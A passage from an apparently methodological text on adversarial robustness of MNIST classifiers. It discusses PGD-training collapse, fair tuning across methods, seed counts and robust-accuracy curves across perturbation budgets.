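The same problem could arise on MNIST. Suppose a team compares a new training method with ordinary PGD training at ε = 0.4, using five random seeds for each. The new method raises the budget gradually from zero, while the ordinary training uses a constant budget and a learning rate copied from experiments at ε = 0.3. Three of the five ordinary runs collapse.

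| Method | Collapsed runs | Mean robust accuracy, all runs | Mean robust accuracy, runs that learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, constant budget | 3 of 5 | 42% | 88% |
| New method | 0 of 5 | 86% | 86% |
| PGD training, gradual budget | 0 of 5 | 89% | 89% |

If the team reports only the mean accuracies of the first two methods, the new one appears 44 points better. If the team trains only one ordinary network and that network collapses, the apparent gain is almost 75 points. But ordinary PGD training with the same budget schedule scores three points higher than the new method, so the whole advantage came from the schedule.

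The 42% average is also misleading by itself, because three networks scored 11.35% and the other two scored about 88%. The number of collapsed runs and the accuracy of the successful ones describe the results much better.

Ismalej and colleagues report the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This difference is zero for a constant classifier, so it would make the collapsed baseline look perfectly robust. Researchers should therefore always report clean and robust accuracy together.

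### A procedure for fair comparisons

The following procedure would catch the problems described above:

1. **Run a pilot sweep.** Train every method at budgets such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45, with several random seeds at each. Choose the main budget by a rule fixed in advance, before comparing the methods' final scores.
2. **Check every run for collapse.** Use the loss curve, both accuracies and the predicted labels. Report how many runs failed and keep them in the results.
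3. **Tune all methods equally.** Give each the same number of trials, the same range of learning rates and the same way of choosing the final network. If one method uses a budget schedule or a warm start, try it with the others too.
4. **Separate training budgets from test budgets.** Let each method choose its training budget using validation images under attack, then test all the networks at the same budgets.
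5. **Plot accuracy over the full range of budgets.** Use the same strong attacks throughout, including one without gradients.
6. **Include a test at 0.5 or slightly above.** If accuracy exceeds 11.35% there, the attack is too weak.

The number of seeds limits what a pilot sweep can rule out. If a recipe collapses in one run out of five on average, the chance of seeing no collapse in five runs is 0.8⁵, or 33%. After n runs without a collapse, a 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

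1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 45% for five runs and 26% for ten. A few successful runs therefore show that a method can train at a budget, but not that it does so reliably.

Equal tuning also requires choosing each method's final network in the same way. Johnson and Rim selected their regularized network from 25 random initializations by validation accuracy, but they describe no such selection for the PGD networks. Yadav and colleagues used the same rule for all models, choosing the settings with the highest clean accuracy on validation images. This rule may exclude settings with slightly lower clean accuracy but much greater robustness.

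Training at the test budget is not always best. The warm-started network of Shaeiri and colleagues, which finished training at 0.4, was more robust at 0.3 than the network trained only at 0.3. If one method may train above the test budget and another may not, their results will partly reflect the difference in allowed training budgets.

A curve of robust accuracy against ε is more informative than a single score because it shows how far images can change before the network misclassifies them. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if it is already wrong on the clean image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. The area under the curve from 0 to 0.5 is therefore the average of d(x), with values above 0.5 counted as 0.5. For a classifier that always predicts "1", the area is 0.1135 × 0.5 = 0.057.

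Networks with the same area can still differ in important ways. A network with 90% accuracy up to ε = 0.25 and 0% beyond that has an area of 0.225, and so does one with 45% accuracy all the way to 0.5. Which is better depends on which perturbations matter in practice, so a comparison should show the whole curve.

Any rise in the curve of accuracy against budget is also a warning sign of a weak attack, because true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. *SORA* shows a network with catastrophic overfitting whose accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist steps of particular sizes, so testing it only at its training budget would have missed the weakness.

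An accuracy curve that stays high at large budgets is also suspicious. Yadav and colleagues found that some of their kernel-based classifiers kept high accuracy under gradient-based attacks at very large budgets. An attack that estimated gradients from the classifiers' outputs then reduced their accuracy substantially. On MNIST, the grey square is an even simpler check at a budget of 0.5.

### Does a smaller budget hide a real weakness?

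One could object that choosing a budget at which every method trains favors the weaker ones. If PGD training often collapses at 0.4 and a new method never does, the new method has an advantage that a comparison at 0.3 would hide. The budget would also depend on the most fragile method, so adding one that fails above 0.1 could lower it to a level where the scores are nearly equal.

This objection is a good reason to report failures at larger budgets, but not to average them into a single score. The method that succeeds most often may not produce the most robust networks. In the invented example, ordinary training at a constant budget is unreliable, but the networks that do learn are slightly more robust than those trained with the new method. Someone might therefore prefer ordinary training if they have time for several runs, and the new method if they have time for only one.

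Whether a collapse counts against a method also depends on how easy it is to fix. If a budget schedule prevents it, the improvement comes from the schedule, which any method can use. If PGD training still collapses after equal tuning, including schedules and warm starts, while the new method trains reliably, the new method has an advantage. Comparing robust accuracy at 0.3 and separately counting collapsed runs at 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45 would show this advantage without confusing it with higher robust accuracy.
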